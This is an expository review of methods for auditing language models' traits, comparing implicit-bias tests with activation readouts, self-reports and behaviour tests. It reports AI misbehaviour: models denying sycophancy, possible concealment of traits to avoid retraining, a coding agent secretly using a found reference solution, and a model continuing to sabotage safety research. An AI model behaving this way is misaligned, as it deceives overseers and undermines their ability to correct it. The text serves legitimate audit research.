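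Schimmack himself attributes most of the variation in scores to measurement error. In Replication Index's *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020), he cites retest correlations of about 0.4 within a few hours and 0.22 to 0.30 within a few days. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues reply that some studies, including the source of the lowest figures, used shortened tests. Their average of 0.50 is a better estimate for the full test, but it doesn't settle the argument, because a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. For example, scores also depend on the ability to switch quickly between tasks, which may well be stable.

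Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues now recommend using "implicit" to mean only that a measure is indirect, without implying that the attitude is unconscious. They say the 1998 paper already used the word to describe the method, although that paper also concluded that its results indicated "the pervasiveness of unconscious forms of prejudice". Fazio's model, with a lot of measurement error, would explain most of these findings without a second attitude.

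### Word associations in language models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the test for language models. GPT-4 did well on explicit tests of bias. For example, when a question about people from two social groups didn't contain enough information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. In the adapted test, the model is given two group labels or names and a shuffled list of words, and must write one of the two labels or names after each word.

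In one example, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities subjects. The bias score adds the stereotypical share of each label's words and subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every assignment follows the stereotype. GPT-4 scored 1 in an example about race, where it assigned "white" to all eight positive words and "black" to all eight negative ones.

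Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found consistent biases on 19 of them. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so current ones may behave differently. The score reflects how consistently a model chooses the stereotypical label, not how strong the association is, so a model with only a slight preference could score high if it acted on that preference every time.

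In a second test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. Across all the decisions in the test, moving from a bias score of 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

The link between GPT-4's word associations and its decisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 did the word task and made the decision in the same prompt. In Kocielnik and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, measuring self-report and behaviour in the same conversation inflated the match between them. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word lists, which may limit how well the results apply to real use. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time,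 and 91% of its answers supported a female student studying science.

Bai and colleagues also compared word associations with an internal measure based on embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent words. They couldn't access GPT-4's embeddings, so they used those of two other OpenAI models. The two measures correlated at 0.36 across prompts and 0.72 after averaging by stereotype, and the word associations predicted GPT-4's decisions better. Word associations were also the better predictor in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, where the researchers could use the model's own embeddings. So an internal measure doesn't necessarily predict behaviour better than a behavioural one, though this comparison favoured the word test because the decisions used similar material.

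Other researchers question how much these associations resemble implicit bias in people. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that simple models of word meaning trained on ordinary text show associations similar to people's IAT results. A language model could therefore reproduce patterns in its training text without having anything like a hidden attitude. The paper's main finding is that reasoning before answering reduces some of the bias, which is roughly what Fazio's model predicts for people with more opportunity to control their answers.

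Models may also be able to identify these biases when asked. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own word associations when prompted to reconsider them. But Bai and colleagues had found that GPT-4 mostly failed to detect bias when it moderated its own responses, so the result seems to depend on what the model is asked to do. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) has a better design for comparing the two kinds of bias. It measures a model's word associations, then asks the same model to reflect on them, so both measures concern the same social groups.

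### How far the comparison with readouts holds

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) and a trait readout from a model's activations are both indirect measures, and both can contradict what the person or model says. For both, it is uncertain which score counts as neutral, and a disagreement with self-reports can be interpreted in more than one way.

The comparison fails in an important way because implicit tests measure behaviour, such as how quickly a person presses a key, while a readout measures part of the process that produces behaviour. Bai and colleagues' word test also measures behaviour, such as writing "girl" after "music", so it is closer to a questionnaire than to a readout. An auditor can take a readout while the model does ordinary work, without giving it a test. Researchers can also steer the model along the same direction they read, whereas psychologists can only try to influence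 an association through what a person sees or does.

Steering therefore allows a much more direct test than any procedure in Forscher and colleagues' meta-analysis, but the results can be just as disappointing, as Kocielnik and colleagues' risk experiments showed.

Random noise is a smaller problem for readouts than for tests of people. People tire and learn when a test is repeated, while a model given the same text twice computes almost identical activations. An auditor can also easily average over thousands of texts. This makes a readout precise, but it may still not measure the intended trait.

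Early publicity for the IAT presented it as a way to discover what people are really like. The University of Washington's press release for the public launch, *Roots of unconscious prejudice affect 90 to 95 percent of people*, said the test could reveal things people might prefer not to know about themselves. An interviewer for University of Washington Magazine told Greenwald that he felt as if there were "someone inside me who possesses attitudes I reject", and Greenwald called it a good description. Greenwald was more careful with CBS News, saying he didn't believe he was prejudiced but did have "the unconscious roots of prejudice".

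People may interpret readouts the same way, as showing a model's real character, because they come from inside the model. If a model describes itself as kind but has a high malice readout, that conclusion should wait until someone has checked which measure predicts its behaviour better. This check came late for the IAT. Harvard Magazine's *Stealthy Attitudes* (2002) reported that the test's website had already collected data from 1.5 million visitors, seven years before Greenwald's meta-analysis of how well the test predicts behaviour.

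## What a disagreement between self-report and readout can mean

Suppose a company updates its chatbot and an auditor tests the new version for sycophancy. On the questionnaire item "I tell people what they want to hear", the model answers 1, "very inaccurate". But when it reviews users' business plans, its activations project much further along the sycophancy direction than the old version's did. This disagreement has at least six possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

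| Explanation | What the auditor should find if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Training taught the model to describe itself favourably | The denial weakens when admitting the trait looks no worse than the alternative |
| The model has no access to the trait | The denial survives every rewording, and raising or lowering the trait doesn't change it |
| The question puts the model in a different state | The readout is high during the reviews but low while the model answers the item |
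| The readout reflects style or topic | The readout is just as high on warm reviews that are honest |
| Both measures are right about different things | The model flatters users in reviews but rarely elsewhere |
| The model conceals the trait | The answer depends on what the model expects an admission to lead to |

As with implicit attitudes in people, the indirect measure isn't necessarily the truer one.

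### Trained self-presentation

Companies train chatbots to be helpful and honest, and a model that has learned to describe itself that way would deny being sycophantic whether or not it was. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, with between 1 and 20 items in each prompt. With 20 items instead of one, GPT-4 rated itself as more agreeable (4.41 out of 5, up from 3.64) and less neurotic (2.02, down from 2.87). All five traits shifted in the flattering direction, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

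The models seem to have reacted to being tested. GPT-4 needed only five items to identify the questionnaire as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and telling it that it was taking one had about the same effect on its scores as asking five items together. Reversing every item cut the shift in scores from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't explain all of it. But GPT-4's answers to single items may have been non-committal rather than frank, since four of the five one-item scores were within about 0.3 points of the middle of the scale.

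Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a possible remedy on nine newer models, replacing ordinary rating scales with comparisons between two equally flattering statements about different traits. Each model answered both formats as 50 invented personas, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The second instruction made scores on the rating scales much more flattering. It shifted scores on the comparisons much less, and the answers to those still largely matched the personas.

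An auditor could adapt this format by asking a model whether "I agree with people to keep them happy" or "I give longer answers than people need" describes it better. If the two faults sound equally bad, the model can't make itself look better by choosing one over the other. Comparing answers under the two instructions is less useful for a model without a persona. A model that always tries to make the best impression would give the same answers under both, so it would look unbiased.

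The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes a similar pattern for values. Models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, in direct self-reports but revealed them in response to indirect prompts.

### Whether the model has access to the trait

Fine-tuned models can sometimes describe what they have learned. Betley, Bao and colleagues showed in January 2025 that models fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour could describe that behaviour, even though the examples never described it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues produced this ability with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible LoRA update. One steering vector recovered nearly all of the fine-tuning's effect on behaviour.

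This suggests that fine-tuning may act like a constant push towards flattery, which affects what the model writes about itself as well as what it writes about a business plan. The model could then describe itself accurately without any self-examination, but its self-description would be inaccurate when the push is absent. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites evidence that models are much worse at describing behaviour that appears only after a narrow trigger.

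In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can detect a passing internal state. The experiment added a vector for a concept, such as "dust" or "secrecy", to a model's activations and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In the successful trials, it reported the injection before writing the concept's name, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

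Lindsey also requires a self-report to be grounded, meaning that the answer would change if the internal state changed. A truthful "I'm not sycophantic" fails this test if the model would have said the same thing even if it were sycophantic. Some of Claude's denials were plainly ungrounded. With "ocean" injected, it denied detecting a thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

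Sycophancy may be harder for a model to detect in itself than an injected concept. A concept such as "ocean" stands out because it has nothing to do with the conversation, but a lasting trait affects most of what the model writes, so it may not stand out.

A false denial doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, either. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection experiment in Gemma 3 27B, then removed the direction associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected the concept and named it correctly in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Training had apparently suppressed reports that the model was able to make. The study also found features that produce a "no" unless earlier features respond to a disturbance, and these kept working after the removal.

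Training can also make accurate reports possible. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, the ability to distinguish the two cases first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, came closer to an auditor's situation by asking a model about an earlier state. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first turn of a conversation, removed it, and then asked about it. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The signal was strongest a few layers before the output and then faded.

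The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering its accuracy from 75% to 38%. Injection also changed Qwen's answers to some confusing questions unrelated to its own state, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty. An auditor should therefore try several wordings before concluding that a model has no access to a trait, and try the same wordings on a version known not to have the trait.

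### Training a model to report what it learned

Kutsyk and Zieliński tried to close the gap between behaviour and self-report by training a small adapter for each model they audited. Their method needs the fine-tuned model and the data used to fine-tune it:

1. Run the model on up to 500 prompts from its fine-tuning data and on the same number of ordinary prompts. The behaviour direction is the difference between the two sets' average activations.
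2. Collect 37 general questions, such as whether there is anything unusual about how the model responds, each with the opening words of a frank answer.
3. Train the adapter to continue these answers, with a penalty if the activations don't point far enough along the behaviour direction.
4. Add another penalty if the model starts to show the behaviour instead of describing it in coherent English.

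The penalty in step 3 is

max(0, 0.2 − cosine),

averaged over eight layers. A cosine of 0.05 with the behaviour direction costs 0.15, and a cosine of 0.2 or more costs nothing. The questions never mention the behaviour, so information about it has to come from the model's weights or from the direction.

The new method was tested on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour, such as switching to French after a rare token. Each version answered 100 questions five times, and a question counted as a success if at least one of the five answers described the target behaviour. The success rate averaged 66%, compared with 39% for Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours. The earlier method's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the behaviour, while the new method's stayed above 10% for every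 version.

These rates overstate how useful the answers would be in an audit. An auditor who doesn't already know the behaviour can't tell which of five answers is right. Of all answers, 29% confidently described a behaviour the model didn't have, about half the rate of the earlier method (59%).

The self-reports sometimes described behavior that was not in the fine-tuning data. One model had learned only to give wrong answers to trivia questions, but began to give false answers more generally. A judge model judged that 420 of its 500 self-reports described this general habit rather than particular trivia. Human raters agreed with only about 30% of such classifications across the models they checked, so the true number is probably much lower.

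The reports depended on whether the model had learned the behaviour as well as on the data. Early in the French training, when the model rarely switched languages on cue, at most 8% of questions succeeded. Once it usually switched, more than half succeeded.

Kutsyk and Zieliński then removed parts of the method, using the French model. These figures count single answers at a fixed point in training, so they are lower than the main results.

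| Version of the method | Accurate reports in English | Answers in French, out of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 16.6% | 7 |
| No penalty for ignoring the behaviour direction | 4.8% | 1 |
| Random direction instead of the behaviour direction | 0% | 0 |
| No training to continue the frank answers | 0% | 498 |
| No penalty for showing the behaviour | 5.2% | 0 |

Training on frank answers alone produced few accurate reports, so reluctance to admit anything unusual can't be the whole cause of the gap. Activating the behaviour direction also produced few accurate reports. The best steering without an adapter produced them in 3.6% of answers, compared with 57% for the adapter at its best checkpoint. Strong steering made the model answer almost entirely in French, and in one of these answers it denied having any unusual characteristics.

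The model probably represented the behaviour but couldn't reliably use that representation to describe itself. The adapter may have created this ability rather than uncovered it, so the results don't show that the original model knew about its behaviour and was hiding it. The smaller differences in the table are also uncertain, because changing the cosine target from 0.2 to 0.15 lowered the rate of accurate reports to 1.8%, and changing it to 0.3 raised the rate to 35.2%.

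None of the behaviours was sycophancy, but an auditor with the update's fine-tuning data could try the method on the chatbot. If the chatbot then reported that it flatters users, the report wouldn't independently confirm the readout. The adapter learns to push activations along a direction, and if that direction is similar to the one behind the readout, the report and the readout will contain the same mistakes.

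### Different moments and contexts

The questionnaire and the readout usually measure the chatbot at different moments. Martorell and Bianchi found that asking for a rating shifts a readout by about three standard deviations, so the chatbot could be in a sycophantic state while reviewing a plan but not while answering a questionnaire item about itself. The auditor can check this by taking a readout while the chatbot answers the item, but a low value there would not show whether the chatbot was sycophantic during the reviews.

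In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) argues that a model's self-descriptions track its state as it writes them. Dadfar had Llama 3.1 70B write 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing. Across 50 runs, the runs with more words like "loop" also had activations whose size changed more smoothly from token to token (r = 0.44). The correlation was close to zero in descriptions of things such as roller coasters. However, repetitive writing could produce both the word "loop" and the smoother activations without the model observing anything. Even if the link is real, it applies to self-examination, not ordinary work.

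The self-report and the readout can also cover different kinds of conversation. Suppose the chatbot flatters users in 80% of plan reviews and 5% of other conversations, and plan reviews make up 10% of its conversations. It then flatters users in 12.5% of conversations overall, so "I rarely flatter people" would be a fair general description, and a high readout on plan reviews would also be correct. Kutsyk and Zieliński studied a more extreme case, a model that gave harmful advice mainly when a prompt mentioned the sea. Asking a model when it behaves a certain way may not help much, because the reports from their adapters often had the right behaviour but made-up triggers.

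If the chatbot doesn't flatter users even in reviews, the readout is most likely wrong. To test whether it measures only tone, the auditor can compare the readout on warm and cold reviews that point out the same flaws.

### Concealment

A model conceals a trait if it has the relevant information but gives a false answer because of what the truth might lead to. None of these studies shows a model spontaneously concealing a character trait. This is still worth testing, and Lindsey warns, as do Bozoukov and colleagues, that better self-knowledge could help models deceive people.

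Concealment is difficult to distinguish from trained self-presentation because both predict more flattering answers when the model recognises a test, as Salecha and colleagues found. A better test is to keep the question the same and change the consequences of the answer. The auditor could tell the model in some conversations that sycophantic versions will be retrained, and in others that they will be released unchanged. A trained habit of favourable self-description should produce similar denials in both cases, while concealment should produce more denials when the model is told that sycophantic versions will be retrained. This works only if the model believes the auditor.

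Occasional admissions are weaker evidence. Kutsyk and Zieliński describe research in which models trained to suppress facts still output them under some conditions. But self-reports also include invented behaviours, so the auditor should check whether a version of the model known not to be sycophantic produces the same admissions.

A model could also affect the readout. When Lindsey told models to write a sentence without thinking about an unrelated word, they represented the word less strongly than when told to think about it, though still more strongly than usual. This is a limited form of control over single concepts.

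### Adding a test of behaviour

The auditor can narrow down the explanations by testing how the chatbot behaves. In the table, high self-report means the chatbot describes itself as sycophantic, and high behaviour means it flatters users in ordinary tasks. Self-report, readout and behaviour are all measured relative to the old version.

| Self-report | Readout | Behaviour | Likeliest reading | Next test |
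| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | High | The model is sycophantic | Repeat with a measure that ignores tone |
| High | High | Low | The behaviour test is too easy, or warmth raised the other two scores | Use more tempting prompts and longer conversations |
| High | Low | High | The direction misses this kind of sycophancy | Rebuild it from new examples |
| High | Low | Low | The model agrees with too many items | Add reversed items and equally flattering pairs |
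| Low | High | High | The model is sycophantic and its self-report is wrong | Reword the questions, then vary the consequences |
| Low | High | Low | The readout reflects style, or the test missed the right context | Match the style, then test the tasks where the readout is highest |
| Low | Low | High | The judge mistakes politeness for flattery, or both other measures miss the trait | Have people rate the same responses |
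| Low | Low | Low | The model is not sycophantic | Test new subjects and possible triggers |

The chatbot is in one of the two rows with a low self-report and a high readout. Its denial is weak evidence against sycophancy if sycophantic models deny the trait almost as often as other models do. Suppose one update in five makes a model sycophantic, and the readout is high for 80% of sycophantic versions and 20% of the others. After a high readout, the probability of sycophancy is 50%. If 90% of sycophantic versions and 95% of the others deny the trait, the denial lowers that probability only to 49%.

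A behaviour test is much more informative. If 70% of sycophantic versions fail it and only 10% of the others do, a failure raises the probability to 87% and a pass lowers it to 24%. This assumes the measures make independent mistakes. If a warm tone causes errors in both the readout and the judge, so that the judge also gives a high rating in half of the readout's false alarms, the probability after a failure is only 57%.

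The self-report, the readout and the judge can all share the same error. Suppose the update only made the chatbot warmer. It might agree that it likes to please people, its warmth might raise the readout, and the judge might mistake that warmth for flattery. In Contreras's study, judges and self-reports may have shared a similar error about responsiveness. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a blunt version of the chatbot could score low on all three measures while still endorsing bad plans.

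To rule out both errors, the auditor can give the chatbot business plans with known mistakes and count how many it points out, with and without a note that the user is proud of the plan. If the note lowers the count, the chatbot is sycophantic in a way that matters to users, whatever its tone.

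## Who can run internal readouts

Most auditors don't have the access needed to read a chatbot's activations. Anyone with a chat window can still test its behavior, for example by planting mistakes in a business plan and counting how many the chatbot points out.

| Access | What it allows | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text answers | Questionnaires, judge ratings, tests of behaviour | Any user |
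| Token probabilities | Scoring every permitted answer to an item, not only the one the model gives | The developer, some paying users, and evaluators by agreement |
| Activations | Trait readouts | The developer, and anyone running an open-weight model |
| Weights | Readouts, steering, and fine-tuning a copy | The same people |
| The training run | Preventative steering of the model that people will use | The developer |

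Outsiders can run an open-weight model themselves and record whatever it computes, because its developer publishes the weights. They usually lack the training data needed to calculate projection differences. They can try preventative steering on their own copy, but everyone else will go on using the developer's version.

### What it costs

The full steering sweep that Zeng and colleagues ran covers 30 combinations of layer and strength. In Qwen3-8B, it takes one GPU around 10 hours per trait, or about three weeks for all 53 traits in their audit. Their quick screen, which only rates unsteered responses, would let an auditor skip the sweep for 40% of the traits in that model and 56% in gpt-oss-20b, but it doesn't produce a direction.

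Ma and colleagues needed only about 2 GPU-hours per model for all five of their traits, on a consumer GPU. That includes writing the responses, judging them and recording the activations. They needed less compute mainly because their interpolation method involves no steering. An auditor who only wants a readout can therefore avoid most of the computation, although checking that the readout measures the trait will add some of it back.

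Hardware is a bigger obstacle for large models, because open weights are not much use to an auditor who can't load them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good consumer GPU. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

Developers already have the hardware to run internal readouts. If the computation grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model 100 times larger than Ma and colleagues' model would need about 200 GPU-hours for the five traits, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. So outsiders lack readouts from closed models because they can't access the activations, rather than because the readouts need too much compute.

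### How one developer uses readouts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the company's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June. The two have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic built readouts for concerns such as dishonesty and awareness of being evaluated, and ran them on every transcript during most of the model's later training. A Claude model sorted the transcripts with the highest scores, and people read the most worrying ones.

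Some of the discoveries had little to do with the readout's name. For example, a readout for "feeling bored" flagged a coding agent that had found the reference solution to its task and used it without telling the user. Readouts are a good way to find problems, but a readout's label doesn't always describe what it flags.

Anthropic never rewarded the model for low readout scores, though it sometimes fixed training problems that the readouts had revealed. Making such fixes puts much less pressure on the model than training against the readouts directly, but over many rounds it could still favour models whose problems the readouts miss.

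The card also compares readouts with self-reports. Claude Opus 4.8 interviewed Mythos 5 about its circumstances, with about 40 interviews for each of 41 starting questions. When a question was about something potentially unpleasant, Mythos 5 rated its feelings from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), and its average was 4.51. Anthropic took readouts for 57 emotions at the token that opens the turn containing the rating, and correlated them with the ratings. The strongest rank correlations were between 0.3 and 0.4 in size, such as 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated".

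A rank correlation of 0.40 means that one ranking accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other, and these are the best results out of 57. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of interviews, because interviews on the same question resemble each other. In the worst case, only the differences between questions matter and there are at most 41 data points, so the strongest of 57 independent, meaningless readouts would reach about 0.4 by chance. The evidence is probably stronger than that, since pleasant emotions went with higher ratings, unpleasant ones with lower ratings, and other Claude models gave correlations of similar size.

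But all the models answered the same questions, and the subject of a question could affect both measures. A question about a model's own retirement might raise its sadness readout and lower its rating without either one reflecting the other. Anthropic warns that these readouts respond to surface meaning and context. Calculating the correlation separately for each question would remove much of this problem.

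Martorell and Bianchi point out that earlier comparisons, including Anthropic's, took the readout after the question. In their own models, the ratings matched that readout much better than one taken before the question. Anthropic could use its existing transcripts to check whether its correlations also fall when the readout comes from the turn before the rating.

The emotion readouts became more positive when the prompt introduced the question as part of an interview by Anthropic's model welfare team. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, an outside review of the card, suggests that training may have taught the model to show positive emotions when it knows it is being tested, strongly enough to affect the readouts. The review also suggests that the choice of baseline could explain the change. Anthropic set the zero point using prompts from distressed users, so the readouts could be more positive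 simply because the interviewer isn't distressed. Repeating the experiment with prompts from joyful users as the baseline would help distinguish the two explanations.

Anthropic also read the interviews in which ratings and readouts differed most. It found no clear case of a model suppressing an internal state, but says it would need to understand the link between the two measures better to be confident. Mythos 5's outputs repeatedly included requests for Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence from its internals. Anthropic suggests that the training data may contain more discussion of the reliability of self-reports than before, and doesn't think the requests come from advanced self-awareness. Outsiders can judge the reasoning in the card, but they can't recalculate the correlations without the activations.

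### What outside evaluators get

Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself, but it gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, an early version of Mythos 5. AISI could read the model's full written reasoning and had special access to token probabilities. Its summary in the card doesn't mention activations.

Text access can still reveal serious problems. When AISI started Mythos 5 off in the middle of sabotaging safety research, the model actively continued 14% of the time, compared with 2% or less for three other Claude models. But AISI tested Mythos 5 before release and reran its tests on the release versions of only the other models, so the rate for the model that customers got may not be exactly 14%.

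The strongest legal route to more access is in the European Union. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models and appoint independent experts to do it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation covering the technical means of access and the protection of confidential information entered into force on 10 August 2026. Its text on EUR-Lex describes access through programming interfaces (APIs) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

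An ordinary API returns text, and source code without the weights can't produce a trained model's activations. Whether the law covers activations therefore depends on those "further" means. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* lists weights alongside APIs and source code in its account of the draft regulation. Anyone with the weights can compute the activations, so the Commission could probably get readouts.

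The EU AI Office can evaluate a model only if the developer's written information is insufficient or a scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Enforcement began in August 2026 for new models, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027.

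The power also belongs to the Commission, so an independent auditor can't use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, evaluations are for checking compliance or investigating systemic risks, so a chatbot that praises bad business plans might not qualify for one. If a voluntary promise to admit outside evaluators doesn't specify the kind of access, a developer could keep it by providing only text.

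### Readouts without handing over the weights

An auditor and a developer could agree on something in between, most simply that the developer takes the readouts for the auditor. The auditor can't build the trait directions without the model's activations, so the auditor sends contrastive prompts, test questions and instructions for the calculation, and the developer sends back scores.

This requires the auditor to trust the developer a lot. The developer could run a different version of the model, try every layer and report the most flattering one, or change the numbers. It also learns the auditor's prompts and could train the next version to do well on them. Fixing the layer in advance helps, but asking for scores at every layer is better because the developer then has no choice about which layer to report.

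A second possibility is an interface that accepts any text and returns only projections. The auditor submits two sets of responses, and the interface builds a direction from them, which it then uses to score new responses. The auditor can choose the test texts after the direction is built and can run as many as the developer allows, but still has to trust that the interface is connected to the right model.

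One partial check uses the last layer, where the model turns its activation h into a score for each possible next token. If u is the vector that the model uses to score a token, then

log p(yes) − log p(no) = (u_yes − u_no) · h.

If h is (2, 1), u_yes is (1, 0) and u_no is (0, 1), the right-hand side is 1, so "yes" should be 2.7 times as likely as "no". If the model gives only those two answers, an auditor who asks the public chatbot the same question 1,000 times at the standard sampling setting should get "yes" about 730 times. A very different count would suggest that the interface and the chatbot use different models. This check catches mistakes and careless substitutions, but a determined developer could return the last layer from the real model and the trait readout from another one.

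In the third arrangement, the auditor works on the developer's premises, runs their own code on the weights, and takes away only the results. This is the strongest of the three because the auditor chooses the layer and can repeat any calculation. The auditor still needs to confirm that the file on that machine is the model the public uses. To help with this, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, when it releases the model. The auditor then checks the hash on site and compares the model's answers with those of the public service.

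The arrangements also work well together. Suppose the developer calculates 10,000 readouts and commits to them by giving the auditor a copy. The auditor then picks 100 at random and repeats them on the premises. If the developer had altered 5% of the scores, the chance of missing every altered one would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or less than 1%. The auditor gets a large audit for the price of a short visit. This works only if the developer can't predict which scores the auditor will pick.

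A provider can substitute one model for another without being dishonest. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a risky subject, Anthropic's apps pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. In Anthropic's tests of attempted misuse, this happened in over half of the conversations. Someone who tests Fable for malice with alarming questions could easily measure Opus instead, so auditors should record which model gave each answer.

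### Reasons for refusing access

The most serious objection to giving auditors access is the risk of theft. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Every extra copy and every extra person with access would add to that risk. This is a good reason not to send auditors the weights, but a weak reason to refuse them an interface that returns projections, since the weights would stay on the developer's machines.

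A developer could also worry that rivals would use activations to copy its model. Anthropic already blocks suspected attempts to copy its models using ordinary text. An interface that scores only a few agreed traits reveals very little about an activation, but one that accepts any direction reveals nearly all of it, because a user can completely recover an activation with 4,096 numbers from its projections onto 4,096 perpendicular directions.

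Trait directions can also be dangerous. Zeng and colleagues decided not to publish their evil direction because other people could use it to steer gpt-oss-20b. That makes sense for an open-weight model. Knowing the direction would help outsiders much less with a closed model, because they can't add it to the activations.

Finally, a developer might fear that the public would misread a high malice score as proof of a malicious model. That fear is reasonable, because many things other than malice can raise the score. But it is a reason to publish behavioural tests alongside the readout, which an auditor should do anyway.

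### From open models to closed ones

Until outsiders can access the activations of closed models, most independent evidence on readouts will come from open-weight models, many of them small. The general method seems to work on closed models too. OpenAI found its toxic persona latent in GPT-4o, and Anthropic researchers found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence its choices.

Specific results are less likely to carry over to closed models. Zeng and colleagues' two models differed in their best steering layers and in how many general traits they resisted, so an auditor has no reason to expect a closed model to match either one. A closed chatbot may also have a hidden system prompt and safety filters that researchers don't reproduce when they run an open model.

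The weak link between self-ratings and readouts is more likely than most findings here to hold across models. Martorell and Bianchi found no improvement from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and Anthropic's correlations for the far more capable Mythos 5 are about the same size as the ones they found with readouts taken after the question. The two studies used different emotions and statistics, so the match is rough. Anthropic had already used self-reports and emotion readouts in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, describes a similar procedure for a later model. If Anthropic's next card also included readouts taken before the question, outsiders could see whether the weakest part of the open-model results holds for a closed model.
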